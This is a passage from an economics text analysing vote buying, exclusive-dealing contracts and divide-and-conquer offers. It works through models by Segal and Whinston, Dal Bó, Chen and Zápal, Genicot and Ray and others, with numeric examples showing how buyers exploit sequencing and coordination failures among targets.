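A target with *wary beliefs* assumes that the buyer chose its other offers to be as profitable as possible, given the offer the target has just seen. Divide and conquer still fails under these beliefs. For it to work as planned, customers must refuse any payment below x*, or the incumbent would offer less. But suppose a customer who was supposed to get nothing receives a small offer. The customer reasons that the incumbent expects a refusal and must therefore be paying x* to enough others. Exclusion will then happen anyway, so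 the customer does better to accept, which contradicts the assumption that customers refuse small payments.

Some beliefs do support the scheme. With *symmetric beliefs*, a customer who gets a surprisingly low offer assumes that everyone else got the same one, concludes that too few will sign, and refuses. But Miklós-Thal and Shaffer show that any belief that supports the scheme is awkward, because the customer has to think either that the incumbent is making other offers that are not in its own interest or that it has misjudged which offers customers will accept.

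Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the standard equilibrium concept for games with hidden information, puts no limits on these beliefs. That explains part of the disagreement, since divide and conquer can be an equilibrium only when theorists allow beliefs other than passive or wary ones.

The two conclusions also concern different questions. A customer who privately receives slightly more than x* should sign regardless of what the others have been offered, because the payment covers the whole loss. An incumbent for which N × π is greater than N* × x* can therefore still force exclusion in secret by making N* such offers, so Segal and Whinston are right that N* × x* is a ceiling on the price of success. But the incumbent cannot convince customers in advance that it will pay that much when it could cheat. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer's result shows that the scheme is not a stable prediction, though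 it doesn't establish that the targets are safe.

Secrecy can even hurt targets who fail to coordinate. When offers are public, customers who sign because they expect everyone else to sign may still be paid something. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer find that these customers get nothing when offers are private, because the incumbent could secretly cut any positive payment without losing the signature or the exclusion. These zero-payment equilibria exist whatever customers believe about unexpected offers.

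Miklós-Thal and Shaffer suggest three reasons sellers might give customers unequal exclusive contracts even if private offers make divide and conquer unstable. One customer may be big enough on its own to bring in the rival, the seller may make a binding public announcement, or it may publish rules about who qualifies for a payment. For example, a loyalty discount for customers above a certain size is hard to withdraw from those who qualify. A lobbyist paying illegal bribes has none of these options, so promises to compensate particular legislators are harder to believe.

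Targets could also remove the secrecy by showing one another their offers. B would then learn about C's penny, and C would learn that B had been dropped and that C's own vote was now decisive. This protects C from being tricked, but it also makes the offers public again, which lets the developer buy the sale for 2.

Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, extended the result for passive beliefs to other settings, including the adoption of new technology, labour relations and settlement negotiations. Landeo and Spier (2008), in *Naked Exclusion: An Experimental Study of Contracts with Externalities*, found in the laboratory that secret offers made it harder for the incumbent to exclude profitably.

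### Friends and rivals

A buyer who has to pay for certainty may also care how the targets feel about one another. *Contracts with Interdependent Preferences* (Ray and Weretka, 2024) studies an employer whose workers choose to work hard or shirk. Each worker puts weight on the others' welfare, positive if they are friends and negative if they dislike each other.

The employer can use either friendship or rivalry among workers. Friends work harder if each one's pay rises when the others do well, because shirking then hurts people they care about. Rivals work harder in a tournament, where one worker's success lowers the pay of the others. If the employer could count on everyone working hard whenever that was an equilibrium, it would gain from strong feelings of either kind.

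But shared rewards may also create a second equilibrium in which everyone shirks, because each worker's effort is worth more when the others work too. To rule it out, the employer has to cut back the team rewards and give up part of the benefit of employing friends. Under natural assumptions about output, tournaments among rivals have only one equilibrium, so the employer doesn't have to make a similar cut. An employer who insists on ruling out the shirking equilibrium may therefore prefer workers who dislike one another.

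Ray and Weretka's result is only an analogy for a buyer of votes, because the workers in it are not selling a decision that harms the group. In the committee, ill feeling would help the developer more directly. Suppose A and B each take pleasure in every other neighbour's loss, weighting it at a tenth of their own. A decisive yes vote then costs each of them only 0.8, and the price of the sale falls from 2 to 1.6. If they instead regret their neighbours' losses to the same degree, a decisive vote costs each of them 1.2 and the developer pays 2.4.

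## Pricing offers made one target at a time

When the developer makes all its offers at once, neighbours who can talk to each other force it to pay 2. It can often pay much less by approaching them one at a time, even if they keep talking and see every offer and answer. Refusing together works when everyone answers at once, because the developer cannot respond. If they answer one by one, the developer can respond to a refusal by offering the next neighbour more, so an early refusal may only change who gets paid.

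### Working backwards through the committee

Suppose the developer gains a lump sum W if the sale passes. It visits A, then B, then C, and stops once it has two votes. A neighbour who accepts an offer is paid immediately and must vote yes. We can find the price by starting with the last visit.

If C is the only neighbour left and the developer needs one more vote, C is pivotal and wants 1. The developer will pay this if W is at least 1. What it has already spent makes no difference, because it can't get that money back.

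If A has accepted and W is at least 1, B knows that refusing will only send the developer on to C, who will sell for 1. The sale will pass either way, so B accepts a penny.

A has to consider what the developer would do if A refused. The developer would then need both B and C, so each of them would be pivotal, and their votes would cost 2.

| Developer's gain | What happens if A refuses | A's price | B's price | Total |
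|---|---|---|---|---|
| W is at least 2 | The developer buys B and C, and the sale passes | a penny | a penny | almost 0 |
| W is between 1 and 2 | The developer gives up | 1 | a penny | about 1 |
| W is below 1 | The developer gives up | – | – | no sale |

Talking does not help the neighbours in the first row. Suppose W is 2.5 and all three promise to refuse. If A refuses, the developer offers B 1.01, and B knows that C will get the same offer. B and C would each gain a cent by breaking the promise. A foresees this and takes the penny at the start. Because the neighbours know the developer is ready to pay two of them in full, the divide-and-conquer offer works as a threat and the developer doesn't have to pay that much.

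A buyer with more to gain can therefore pay less. A developer that gains 1.5 pays about 1, while one that gains 2.5 pays 0.02, because the neighbours believe the second developer will keep making offers after a refusal.

Chen and Zápal (2021), in *Sequential Vote Buying*, solve this game for committees of any size, whose members may oppose the proposal to different degrees. They offer it as another explanation of the Tullock paradox, one that doesn't rely on pivotal bribes, and warn that a low price doesn't mean the members hardly minded. The buyer still needs money to back the threat. In their version with promised payments, the buyer can't get the votes cheaply if its budget is smaller than the total loss of the least opposed members whose votes it needs, so a lobbyist who spends very little may still need access to a lot of money.

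### A hundred customers

Segal and Whinston apply the same reasoning to exclusive dealing in their fourth proposition. As before, N is the number of customers, N* the threshold, π the seller's gain from each customer and x* each customer's loss. Unlike in the committee case, a signed contract earns the seller π even if the rival enters. Once s customers have signed, shutting out the rival earns the seller another π from each of the N − s who have not.

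Suppose so many customers have refused that the seller cannot afford another refusal. Everyone it has yet to approach is now pivotal and wants x*. The seller carries on if

(N* − s) × x* ≤ (N − s) × π,

which means that it must already have at least

(N* × x* − N × π) / (x* − π)

signatures.

With N = 100, π = 10, x* = 14 and a threshold of 94, the seller can still reach the threshold after six refusals. After the sixth, it carries on only if it already has at least (1,316 − 1,000) / 4 = 79 signatures. With exactly 79, it would break even on the rest, paying the last 15 customers 14 each, or 210, and earning 10 from each of those 15 and the six who refused, also 210.

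Next, suppose that five customers have refused, so the seller can survive one more refusal. If it already has 79 signatures, the next customer is not pivotal, because the seller would carry on after a sixth refusal. That customer signs for nothing. The seller therefore has to pay only for the signatures it needs to reach 79, and putting 79 in place of 94 in the formula gives 26.5, or 27 after rounding up. Repeating the step gives the general rule:

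S₀ = N*, and Sₖ = (Sₖ₋₁ × x* − N × π) / (x* − π), rounded up.

Sₖ is the number of signatures the seller must already have to be willing to continue when it can survive k − 1 more refusals. Here the sequence is 94, 79, 27, −155. A negative value means the seller would continue even with no signatures. It would do so with only two refusals to spare, and it starts with six. The first customer therefore cannot save the rival by refusing, so it signs without payment, as does every later customer. Simultaneous offers to customers who coordinate would have cost the seller 1,316, more than the 1,000 it stands to gain.

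The outcome changes abruptly as the threshold rises.

| Signatures needed | Refusals the seller can survive | Sequence | Offers in turn | Simultaneous offers to coordinated customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 6 | 94, 79, 27, −155 | free | 1,316, too expensive |
| 97 | 3 | 97, 90, 65, −22 | free | 1,358, too expensive |
| 98 | 2 | 98, 93, 76, 16 | seller gives up | 1,372, too expensive |

With a threshold of 98, the seller would have to pay the first 76 customers 14 each before the others became dispensable, for a total of 1,064, which is 64 more than it would gain. A difference of one signature in a hundred therefore determines whether the seller gets the whole market for nothing or doesn't try. Nobody can measure a real market's threshold that precisely, so the model is of little use near the boundary.

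There can be a range of values of π, between failure and free success, where the seller has to pay some customers. If π rises from 10 to 11, a seller that needs 98 signatures pays 58 customers in full, at a cost of 812, and signs the rest for nothing. If π rises to 12.5, it pays nobody. The price again falls as the buyer's gain rises. A model by the economists Garance Genicot and Debraj Ray has the same pattern of full payments followed by none.

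### Why small targets are easy to capture

Each step of the sequence multiplies the gap between Sₖ and N by x* / (x* − π), apart from rounding. In the example, this factor is 3.5, so with a threshold of 94 the gap grows from 6 to 21 and then to about 73, and the next step takes it past 100. The number of steps needed depends on the fraction of customers who must sign, and hardly at all on the number of customers. But the number of refusals the seller can tolerate grows with the size of the group. This is the reasoning behind Segal and Whinston's corollary that a seller facing enough small customers excludes its rival for free.

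If each of the 100 customers in the failed case is split into two customers of half the size, the seller needs 196 signatures out of 200. The size of the market and the 98% threshold haven't changed, but the seller can now tolerate four refusals instead of two. The sequence becomes 196, 186, 151, 29 and then a negative number, so the seller gets all the signatures without paying anything. Splitting customers doesn't help when every customer must sign, because the number of refusals the seller can tolerate stays at zero.

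Votes can be even cheaper. Suppose each member of the committee of 101 loses 1 if the proposal passes. By Chen and Zápal's reasoning, a buyer who pays on the spot and gains just over 2 from its passage can buy the 51 votes it needs for almost nothing. Simultaneous offers to coordinated members would cost it 51.

The members could defeat this buyer if the first 26 of them refused. Suppose they all promise to refuse. After 25 refusals, the buyer offers the 26th member slightly more than 1, which fully compensates that member, who accepts. The buyer then needs 50 more votes and can get them for pennies. The first 25 members gain nothing by refusing, and since they can foresee this, none of them has a reason to turn down the first offer of a penny.

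Segal and Whinston also argue that a seller benefits if it can return to customers who refused. In the committee of three, a developer that gains 1.5 has to pay A 1, because A can stop the sale by refusing. Suppose the developer can return to A after visiting B and C. If A refuses the first time, the developer still has three visits left and needs two votes, the same position it started in. It then pays B 1 and C a penny, and the sale passes. Since refusing would only mean that B gets the 1, A accepts a penny, and then B does too. The developer pays almost nothing in total, compared with about 1 when it can't return to A.

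Being able to return to targets does not help the buyer in every model. Chen and Zápal point out that a target who expects another visit may hold out for a better offer. In Segal and Whinston's model, competition among the targets outweighs this incentive to hold out, while in Genicot and Ray's model, the ability to return hurts the buyer. Chen and Zápal attribute the difference to whether the bargaining has a final round.

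### Money now or money later

The developer that gains 1.5 succeeds only because it pays A at once. Money already spent no longer counts against carrying on, so its threat to go on to C if B refuses is believable. If the developer instead promised to pay A only when the sale passed, completing the sale would be worth only 0.5 to it after A accepted, so it would not pay C 1 if B refused. B would then be pivotal and demand 1 as well. The developer would have to pay 2 in all, so it would give up.

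Chen and Zápal find that when the buyer promises payments, a proposal passes only if the buyer's gain exceeds the combined losses of the least opposed members whose votes it needs. The same condition applies to simultaneous offers to a coordinated committee, so approaching members in turn doesn't help the buyer win more often. But when the buyer does win this way, it pays almost nothing unless the vote has to be unanimous. With promises, the buyer can win over the committee of 101 only if it gains more than 51, whereas a gain of just over 2 is enough if it pays up front.

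Legislatures use both promises and up-front payments. A party leader who adds a local project to a bill is making a promise, because the member gets the project only if the bill passes. A leader who campaigns for a member in return for a vote is paying up front. Chen and Zápal show that buyers do better with up-front payments, even though they sometimes pay more, because they spend more only where promises would have failed. Substantial payments to a few members do not necessarily mean that the group has bargained well.

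The near-zero prices also depend on members being patient. A member who cannot stop a proposal by refusing can still delay it, so members want some compensation for losing sooner. If delaying a loss by one period makes it feel 5% smaller, a member whose vote is not decisive asks for about 5% of the loss.

### When targets can name their price

Suppose now that each neighbour, rather than the developer, names the price, and the developer can only accept or refuse. The last neighbour it needs will ask for the whole of W, so the developer gains nothing by reaching that stage and will pay nothing for an earlier vote. A won't sell for nothing, because a refusal would leave B in the same position as A and so stop the sale. No sale takes place, however large W is.

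*Collective hold-up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2023) models a buyer who meets uncommitted targets at random, with no final round, until enough have signed. At each meeting, the buyer makes the offer with a fixed probability, and otherwise the target does. If targets make most of the offers, those who sign late can take much of the buyer's gain, so the buyer won't pay much to those who sign early. Every target would therefore rather be among the last to sign, and many meetings end without a deal.

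The buyer doesn't need much bargaining power to prevent delay. In one example, the buyer needs four signatures out of five and gains as much as each target does. If it makes 1% of the offers, there is delay at every stage but the last. At 10%, only the first signature is delayed, and at 20% there is no delay. When the buyer's gain is larger relative to the targets', the targets have more reason to hold out and the delays grow.

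These targets want the buyer to succeed, as residents might want a new railway. Delay hurts them, and if the buyer's gain is large enough, they can end up better off when the buyer makes all the offers. For targets who lose from the buyer's success, delay would postpone their loss.

The longer version, *Collective Hold-Up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2022), allows the buyer's success to harm those who don't sign. This makes holding out less attractive, but delay can still occur. Negotiations can collapse completely when only non-signers gain from the buyer's success, as when shareholders sell to a bidder who will improve the company. Both versions support the general point that strong targets are harder to buy, but neither covers a committee in which everyone loses, so neither gives a price for that case.

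Iaryczower and Oliveros find that when both the buyer and the targets are patient, the delay disappears as long as the buyer sometimes gets to make the offer. A patient buyer can turn down every expensive demand until its own turn comes. The targets also compete with one another, while the buyer has no competitor. The targets' protection comes from making most of the offers to a buyer in a hurry, rather than from their own patience.

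### Members with a veto

A veto protects its holder more reliably. If selling the green requires A's vote and one other, A is always pivotal and always gets 1, even from a very rich developer. B and C still sell their votes for almost nothing, because the developer needs only one of them.

In exclusive dealing, a veto can change the outcome as well as the price. In *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers* (Chen and Zápal, 2022), customers differ in size, so one may be large enough to bring in the rival alone. Suppose a small customer has size 1 and a large one has size 3. For each unit of size, the monopoly price earns the seller 10 and costs the customer 12. The rival stays out only if the large customer signs, and the seller must pay that customer 36 to sign.

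The seller approaches the small customer first. If that customer refuses, the seller will pay the large one 36 to sign, because shutting out the rival would be worth 40. The small customer expects the monopoly price either way, so it signs for nothing. That secures the seller 10, and signing the large customer would add only 30 for the same payment of 36. The seller no longer has a reason to carry out the threat that persuaded the small customer, so it leaves the large one unsigned. The rival enters, the large customer gets the low price, and the small customer is stuck with a contract that costs it 12.

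If the seller had to make both offers at once, it would pay the large customer 36, shut out the rival and make a profit of 4. If it makes them in turn, it lets the rival in and earns 10. The small customer is no worse off than under simultaneous offers, and the rival is better off. Segal and Whinston found that when customers are identical, approaching them in turn makes exclusion more likely. Chen and Zápal show that it can have the opposite effect when some customers have a veto. Their result means a court cannot treat a rival's entry as proof that the contracts did no harm.

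The lesson about rich buyers also has limits. In another example, a seller with a moderate profit per customer pays the veto holder and shuts out the rival. If that profit rises far enough, the seller can sign up the small customers for nothing and then prefers to leave the veto holder unsigned and let the rival in.

### Whom to approach first

The order of visits made no difference in the committee of three, because the neighbours were identical. When they aren't, the cheapest first target may be the one who objects most. Suppose that three members would lose 1, 2 and 3, that the buyer needs two votes and gains 3.5, and that it pays only if the proposal passes. If the member who would lose 1 is approached first and refuses, the other two votes would cost 5, more than the buyer would gain. That member can therefore block the proposal and demands full compensation. The member who would lose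 2 can also block it, because the other two votes would cost 4. But the member who would lose 3 can't, because the buyer can get the other two votes for 3, so this member sells for almost nothing. The buyer then needs only one more vote, and neither remaining member is pivotal.

Chen and Zápal suggest that this could explain why lobbyists spend time on opponents. They cite studies showing that American lobbyists meet members of Congress from the other side, and that lobbyists for freer trade approach its strong opponents. Lobbyists may have simpler reasons, such as trying to change an opponent's mind, and we can't tell from the meetings alone which explanation is right.

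In *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities*, Münster and Reisinger (2026) instead consider targets who differ in bargaining power, defined as the chance of getting to make the offer. A buyer negotiates with two targets in turn, and each deal may help or harm the other target. If each deal harms the other target, the buyer should start with the stronger one, which is also better for the buyer than negotiating with both at once.

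The buyer prefers to negotiate first with the stronger target, meaning the one that more often makes the offer, for two reasons. One is that the first target to sign expects the second deal to harm it. If the buyer makes the first offer, that offer has to cover the harm. If the target makes it, the most the buyer will pay depends on what the buyer could earn from the other target alone, not on the expected harm. The other reason is that starting with the stronger target leaves the buyer with more power in the second negotiation. Because the buyer will keep more of the gains from the second deal, it takes better account of them when agreeing the first.

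If the deals help the other target, the buyer often prefers to start with the weaker target. Negotiation handbooks also advise getting the easy parties on board first, but this is poor advice for a buyer whose deals harm the other target.

In Münster and Reisinger's main model, a target who doesn't sign is unaffected by the other target's deal, whereas a neighbour who refuses still loses the green if the proposal passes. They report that their results hold when non-signers are affected too, but their targets negotiate over quantities such as vaccine doses, and the buyer has no threshold to reach. In a vote, the buyer may do worse by starting with a strong bargainer whose refusal would sink the proposal than with a weak one whose refusal would not.

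## Why coordinated targets still give way in the Genicot–Ray model

A buyer can make some offers at the same time and others one by one. For example, a landowner who wants workers could sign up several families this year and approach the rest individually later. In *Contracts and externalities: How things fall apart*, Genicot and Ray (2006) studied a buyer who can plan its offers this way, and assumed that the targets can coordinate whenever offers arrive. They found that the targets still give way.

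### The assumptions

A free target, one who has not signed, gets a higher payoff when more targets are still free. The buyer in this model offers each target a wage for life, and the offer cannot depend on how other targets answer at the same time (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, 2019).

At any date, a group of targets can change their answers together if the change makes them better off and each new answer is best for the target who gives it. This rules out miscoordination, much as coalition-proofness does. But the targets can't enforce promises about what they will do later.

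Bonded labour shows how a target's alternatives can depend on what other targets do. In *Bonded Labor and Serfdom* (2001), Genicot argues that workers often choose bondage because they lack better options, and that the existence of bondage may itself remove those options. Each worker's choice is then voluntary, although all the workers might be better off if bondage did not exist.

The model fits a committee less well. In Genicot and Ray's model, a target who signs no longer cares how many others are free, but the neighbours lose their green if the sale passes, whether or not they sold their votes. Louis-Sidois and Musolff point out this difference. Because of it, the model's prices don't apply directly to votes, although its reasoning about timing does.

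### When the buyer has one chance with each target

If the buyer can approach each target only once, the model has a unique equilibrium with two phases. In the *temptation phase*, the buyer simultaneously offers some of the targets good terms, which vary from one target to another. In the *exploitation phase*, it approaches the others one at a time, and the price drops sharply to near the lowest payoff a free target can have.

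The earlier example of three members whose losses rise gradually shows how this can happen. Suppose A, B and C now receive their payoffs every year. A free member gets 3 a year while all three are free, 2 while two are free, and 1 when alone. A member who signs gets only the buyer's wage. The buyer gains 2.4 a year from each signature, and everyone values a payment 5% less if it comes a year later. Assume that a tiny extra sum persuades an indifferent member to sign.

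Ranked simultaneous offers of 3, 2 and 1 would cost the buyer 6 a year. To see whether it could pay less by approaching the members in turn, we start where A has signed and the buyer approaches B.

If B refuses, the buyer will go on to C. With B free for good, C can keep 2 a year by refusing, so C's price is 2. The buyer will pay that, because it gains 2.4. B would therefore get 2 this year and 1 in every later year. At a 5% discount, the current year makes up 5% of the value of a permanent income, so refusing is worth as much to B as a steady

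0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.05 a year.

B signs for 1.05. A year later C, now the only free member, signs for 1.

If A refuses, A stays free for good, which makes B and C more expensive. B would want 3 a year, because the buyer could not afford to sign C after a second refusal. Once B had signed, C would want 2. Signing both would cost the buyer 5 a year and bring in only 4.8, so the buyer would give up. A can therefore keep 3 a year by refusing and won't sign for less.

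The buyer pays 3 + 1.05 + 1 = 5.05 a year, compared with 6 for simultaneous offers. It can't avoid the expensive first offer by starting with B or C, because whoever receives the first offer can stop the buyer. Paying A in full reduces what B and C can get by staying free. It also makes the buyer's threat believable, since the buyer can now afford to carry on after a refusal.

The buyer has to make its offers to B and C at different times. If it offered them 1.05 and 1 in the same year, they would agree to refuse and keep 2 each for good, and neither would want to break the agreement. When B has to answer first, C can promise to refuse later, but B knows that C will do better by accepting when the offer comes. *Competing for Loyalty* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2015) quotes Genicot and Ray's explanation that targets accept low offers because "other agents must succumb to the sequential onslaught."

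The buyer could save a year by approaching B at the same time as A, at the same prices, as long as C's offer came later.

With a fourth member, D, the temptation phase includes two people, who sign for different amounts. Suppose a free member gets 4 a year when all four are free, and the other figures stay the same. A can stop the buyer by refusing, so A gets 4. B can still stop it after A signs, so B gets 3. Once B signs, nobody can stop it, so C signs for 1.05 and D for 1. The wages total 9.05 a year against a gain of 9.6, which leaves the buyer a small profit even after allowing for the delay. Offers to all four at once would have cost 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, more than the gain, so the buyer succeeds only because it can spread its offers over time.

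### How much the members gain by coordinating

Coordination helps the three members, because without it the buyer could sign them all for 3 a year instead of 5.05. But if they had all stayed free, they would have had 9 a year between them.

Nearly all the benefit goes to A, who gets as much by signing as by staying free. B and C each lose almost 2 a year. A is the only member who could stop the buyer and the only one who loses nothing by letting it succeed. The members are otherwise identical, so the order in which the buyer approaches them decides who is fully compensated.

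A buyer with more to gain may not have to compensate anyone in full. If each signature is worth 2.7 a year, the buyer can still profit after A refuses, because signing B and C would cost 5 and bring in 5.4. If A refused, A would get 3 for one year and 1 a year after that, which is worth the same as 1.10 every year, so A signs for 1.10.

| | A | B | C | D | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
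| Three members, buyer gains 2.4 per signature | 3 | 1.05 | 1 | – | 5.05 |
| Three members, buyer gains 2.7 per signature | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1 | – | 3.15 |
| Four members, buyer gains 2.4 per signature | 4 | 3 | 1.05 | 1 | 9.05 |

When the buyer gains 2.7, coordination raises the members' combined wages only from 3 to 3.15. As in Segal and Whinston's model of exclusive dealing, a buyer who can withstand a refusal can get signatures cheaply.

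Coordination protects the members from a buyer with less to gain. If each signature is worth 1.5 a year, a buyer facing members who can't coordinate would sign all three at 1 each and make a profit. Against coordinated members, it would have to pay 6 a year to gain 4.5, so it would leave them alone. The claim that coordinated targets cannot keep their best payoff therefore holds only when the buyer has enough to gain.

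These prices also depend on the members knowing what the buyer gains. A buyer who gains 2.4 would save 1.90 a year on A's wage if it could convince A that it gained 2.7. To predict a real price, an analyst would need to know both the buyer's gain and how large the targets believe it to be.

### When the buyer can come back

In the second version of the model, the buyer can approach the same target repeatedly, so whether a target gains by refusing depends on what the buyer will offer next. That offer depends in turn on what the buyer expects targets to accept. Different expectations can therefore support different outcomes, and the model has many equilibria.

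In some equilibria, the targets force the buyer to wait, but they always give way within a finite time. The working version of the paper, Genicot and Ray (2003), adds that the longest possible delay grows without limit as everyone becomes more patient. Even so, the targets' average payoff, with later years discounted, stays below what they would get if everyone remained free, and the gap does not shrink to zero.

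Targets can delay for longer and longer without ever getting close to their best payoff, and a rough calculation with the three members helps explain why. The buyer can end the delay in any year by offering them 3, 2 and 1 simultaneously. These offers should succeed even if the buyer could return later, because it never needs to pay anyone more than they would get if everyone stayed free. They leave the buyer with 7.2 − 6 = 1.2 a year.

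The best the buyer could ever hope for is to sign all three for 1 each, because a free member always gets at least that. This would leave it with 7.2 − 3 = 4.2 a year. It is willing to wait T years for such a bargain only if

4.2 × 0.95^T ≥ 1.2,

which means that T can be at most 24. A group that tried to hold out for longer would find the buyer making the 3, 2 and 1 offers instead.

| Value lost by waiting a year | Longest wait the buyer would accept | Each member's average payoff after that wait |
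|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 years | about 2.4 |
| 1% | 124 years | about 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 1,252 years | about 2.4 |

In the last column, the members get 3 a year while they wait and 1 a year afterwards. More patient members put up with a longer wait, but they also care more about the years that follow it. These effects cancel out, so the average stays near 2.4 instead of rising to 3. These figures are upper limits, and the longest delay in an actual equilibrium could be shorter.

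The length of the delay in years depends on why patience rises. If people come to care more about the distant future, the targets may hold out for longer. But theorists also use high patience to represent offers that come in quick succession. If money still loses 5% of its value over a year but the buyer can make an offer every week, the longest wait is about 1,270 rounds, which is still only 24 years. For a real group, the delay is therefore better measured in years than in rounds of bargaining.

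In the model, delay only postpones the targets' loss. Outside the model, delay can be valuable because the buyer might run out of money, a court might intervene, or the targets might use the time to arrange an enforceable pact.

### What the result depends on

The buyer's saving depends on the contracts being permanent. If B and C could cancel at any time and the buyer could not sign them again, they would leave together and get 2 each, unless the buyer paid at least 2 to one of them and 1 to the other. That would bring the total wage bill back up to 6. Iaryczower and Oliveros see such irreversibility as common when buyers approach targets in turn. A shareholder who has sold to a corporate raider can't undo the sale, and a party figure who has publicly backed a candidate loses credibility by switching.

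The buyer has to be bound by the contract too. Once B and C have signed, A would get only 1 a year outside the contract, so the buyer would want to cut A's wage from 3. If A expects this, a promise of 3 a year won't be enough to get A to sign. The buyer could avoid this by paying the contract's whole value in advance, which is 60 at a 5% annual discount rate. A group is safer than the model suggests if the buyer can neither commit itself nor raise that much money.

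Permanent agreements do not always hurt a group. In *Principal-Agent Relationships*, Ray summarises his work with the economist Kyle Hyndman on agreements that can be changed only if every signatory consents. Without externalities, the players eventually reach an efficient outcome. With externalities, three players each have enough veto power to achieve a similar result, but some four-player games stay inefficient wherever they start. These players can make agreements with one another, whereas Genicot and Ray's targets can sign only with the buyer.

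Being able to revise contracts does not always help either. Gomes, in *Multilateral contracting with externalities*, studies contracts that people write and renegotiate over time. If a contract among everyone is efficient, they reach it without delay. If it is inefficient and contracts benefit outsiders, delays arise, and some of the inefficiency can remain even when bargaining becomes almost frictionless. Genicot and Ray's targets are instead harmed by one another's contracts, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts theirs.

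The three members get 9 a year if they all stay free, while the buyer gains at most 7.2 from signing them all. If they could enforce an agreement to refuse, the buyer could not afford to buy them out. B and C could also pay A to refuse, since they would gain nearly 4 a year between them if A did, while the buyer could add at most 2.15 to A's wage before it lost money. But talking does not make either agreement binding. Once A had refused and the buyer had given up, B and C would have no reason to pay unless something forced them to.

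The buyer's threat to go on to C after B refuses is believable because C's signature is worth 2.4 by itself. If the buyer instead got its 7.2 a year only when all three signed, a refusal by B would end the scheme, because C's signature alone would be worthless. B would then want 2 rather than 1.05, and the total would again be 6, so approaching members in turn would save the buyer nothing. An analyst should therefore ask what a buyer gains from partial success before assuming that it will continue after a refusal.

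The lowest prices are possible only when the targets are patient, as in Chen and Zápal's model. If a year's delay halved the value of a payment, B's price would be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.50 a year rather than 1.05.

Iaryczower and Oliveros find that when either of two rival buyers would harm a group by succeeding, its members are better off facing both, each trying to win over a majority first, than facing only one. A member who refuses a single buyer's offer may never get another, and may then suffer the loss without compensation. A second buyer makes this less likely, so members can bargain harder.

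The result reverses when the buyers' plans would benefit the group. Members then gain by letting others sign, and competition gives them fewer chances to do so. The published version, Iaryczower and Oliveros (2017), confirms both results. A rival buyer whose own plan is harmful raises the members' compensation but doesn't necessarily prevent the harm.

### When both sides can make offers

In Genicot and Ray's model, the buyer makes all the offers. If the three members could instead name their prices simultaneously, they would all ask for more than 2.4 and stay free. One might expect that sharing the right to make offers would lead to an outcome between these two, and that a buyer would always gain from a larger share of that right.

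Galasso (2008), in *Coordination and bargaining power in contracting with externalities*, builds on Genicot and Ray's model by combining simultaneous offers from the buyer and simultaneous offers from the targets in one bargaining process. The targets can coordinate, but the bargaining itself can break their coordination. The outcome can be very different from when only one side makes offers, and the buyer's payoff can fall as its bargaining power rises.

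This means an analyst can't assume that making more of the offers makes targets safer under every bargaining procedure. A group should be wary of giving up something valuable just to gain more say over the terms.

### What a lone holdout can fall back on

In *Contracting with Externalities and Outside Options*, Bloch and Gomes (2004) let any player propose a coalition and offer payments to those who join. Players can also leave the negotiations for good. The central distinction is whether the payoff from leaving depends on what the remaining players do.

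If a player's payoff from leaving does not depend on what the others do, an efficient equilibrium exists when players are very patient. A player who leaves early wastes part of what a full agreement would have produced. By staying one more round, that player keeps the same option to leave and may get to propose the full agreement and collect some of the gain. In the published version, Bloch and Gomes show that every equilibrium of the type they study is efficient in this case, provided players avoid coordination failures.

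If the payoff from leaving depends on the others, all the equilibria may be inefficient. Bloch and Gomes give a three-player example in which two players always join up first. Each side then may get a large payoff if it alone leaves. Both sides leave with some probability, and the players can lose the gains from a full agreement.

Bloch and Gomes also apply their model to a buyer who signs contracts with several identical targets. If each contract harms those who have not signed, the buyer first signs a subset of the targets to worsen the alternatives of the rest, then signs the rest. If contracts help those who have not signed, the buyer signs everyone in one step. The two-step sequence resembles Genicot and Ray's two phases despite the different bargaining rules, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on one particular set of rules.

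Bloch and Gomes's efficiency results give targets only limited reassurance. They assume that an agreement among everyone, including the buyer, produces the largest total payoff. That assumption fails in the example with A, B and C, where signing everyone produces 7.2 a year but destroys 9. Even where it holds, an efficient outcome can leave the targets worse off than before if the buyer keeps the gains.

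The distinction points to a defence that requires no coordination. If a free member got 3 a year whatever the others did, the buyer would have to pay 9 a year and would give up. A smaller guarantee can also work. Suppose someone promises every free member at least 2.2 a year. A would still want 3, and B and C would want 2.2 each. The total of 7.4 is more than the buyer's gain of 7.2, so the buyer would make no offers. The members would all stay free and get 3, so the guarantor would never have to pay. But the members must believe that the guarantor could pay, because a member who doubts it will again sign for little more than 1.

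## Payment schemes that talk among targets cannot defeat

Genicot and Ray's buyer overcomes coordination among its targets by spreading its offers over time. A developer who has to make all its offers at once cannot do that, and in the committee of three it pays 2 if the neighbours can talk to each other. But that price assumes that the developer pays a fixed sum for each yes vote and that the neighbours know how much each of them stands to lose. If either assumption fails, the developer may get the sale for much less.

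### Compensation that never falls due

In Dal Bó's pivotal bribe, the developer promises each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus 1 if that vote proves decisive. A neighbour then faces these payoffs:

| | Neither of the others votes yes | One of the others votes yes | Both of the others vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote yes | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.99 |
| Vote no | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the two outer columns, as with the simple penny offer, the neighbour's vote doesn't change the result, so a yes vote earns a penny. In the middle column, a yes vote passes the sale and causes the neighbour a loss of 1, but the developer pays 1.01. Voting yes is therefore better by a penny in every case, so it is strictly dominant. All three neighbours vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the developer pays three cents in total.

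The neighbours could keep a promise to refuse the simple penny offer because a decisive yes vote hurt whoever cast it. The pivotal bribe removes that deterrent. Suppose A and B promise each other to refuse the bribe while C accepts. If A breaks the promise, A's vote is decisive, so A collects 1.01 and comes out a penny ahead, while B loses 1. B has the same incentive to break the promise.

Dal Bó assumes the members can talk and agree on a plan, but finds that talking doesn't help them because they have no other equilibrium to move to. Unanimous acceptance is coalition-proof here, although each neighbour would be 0.99 better off if all three refused. To reach that outcome, they would need an enforceable pact or a different voting rule.

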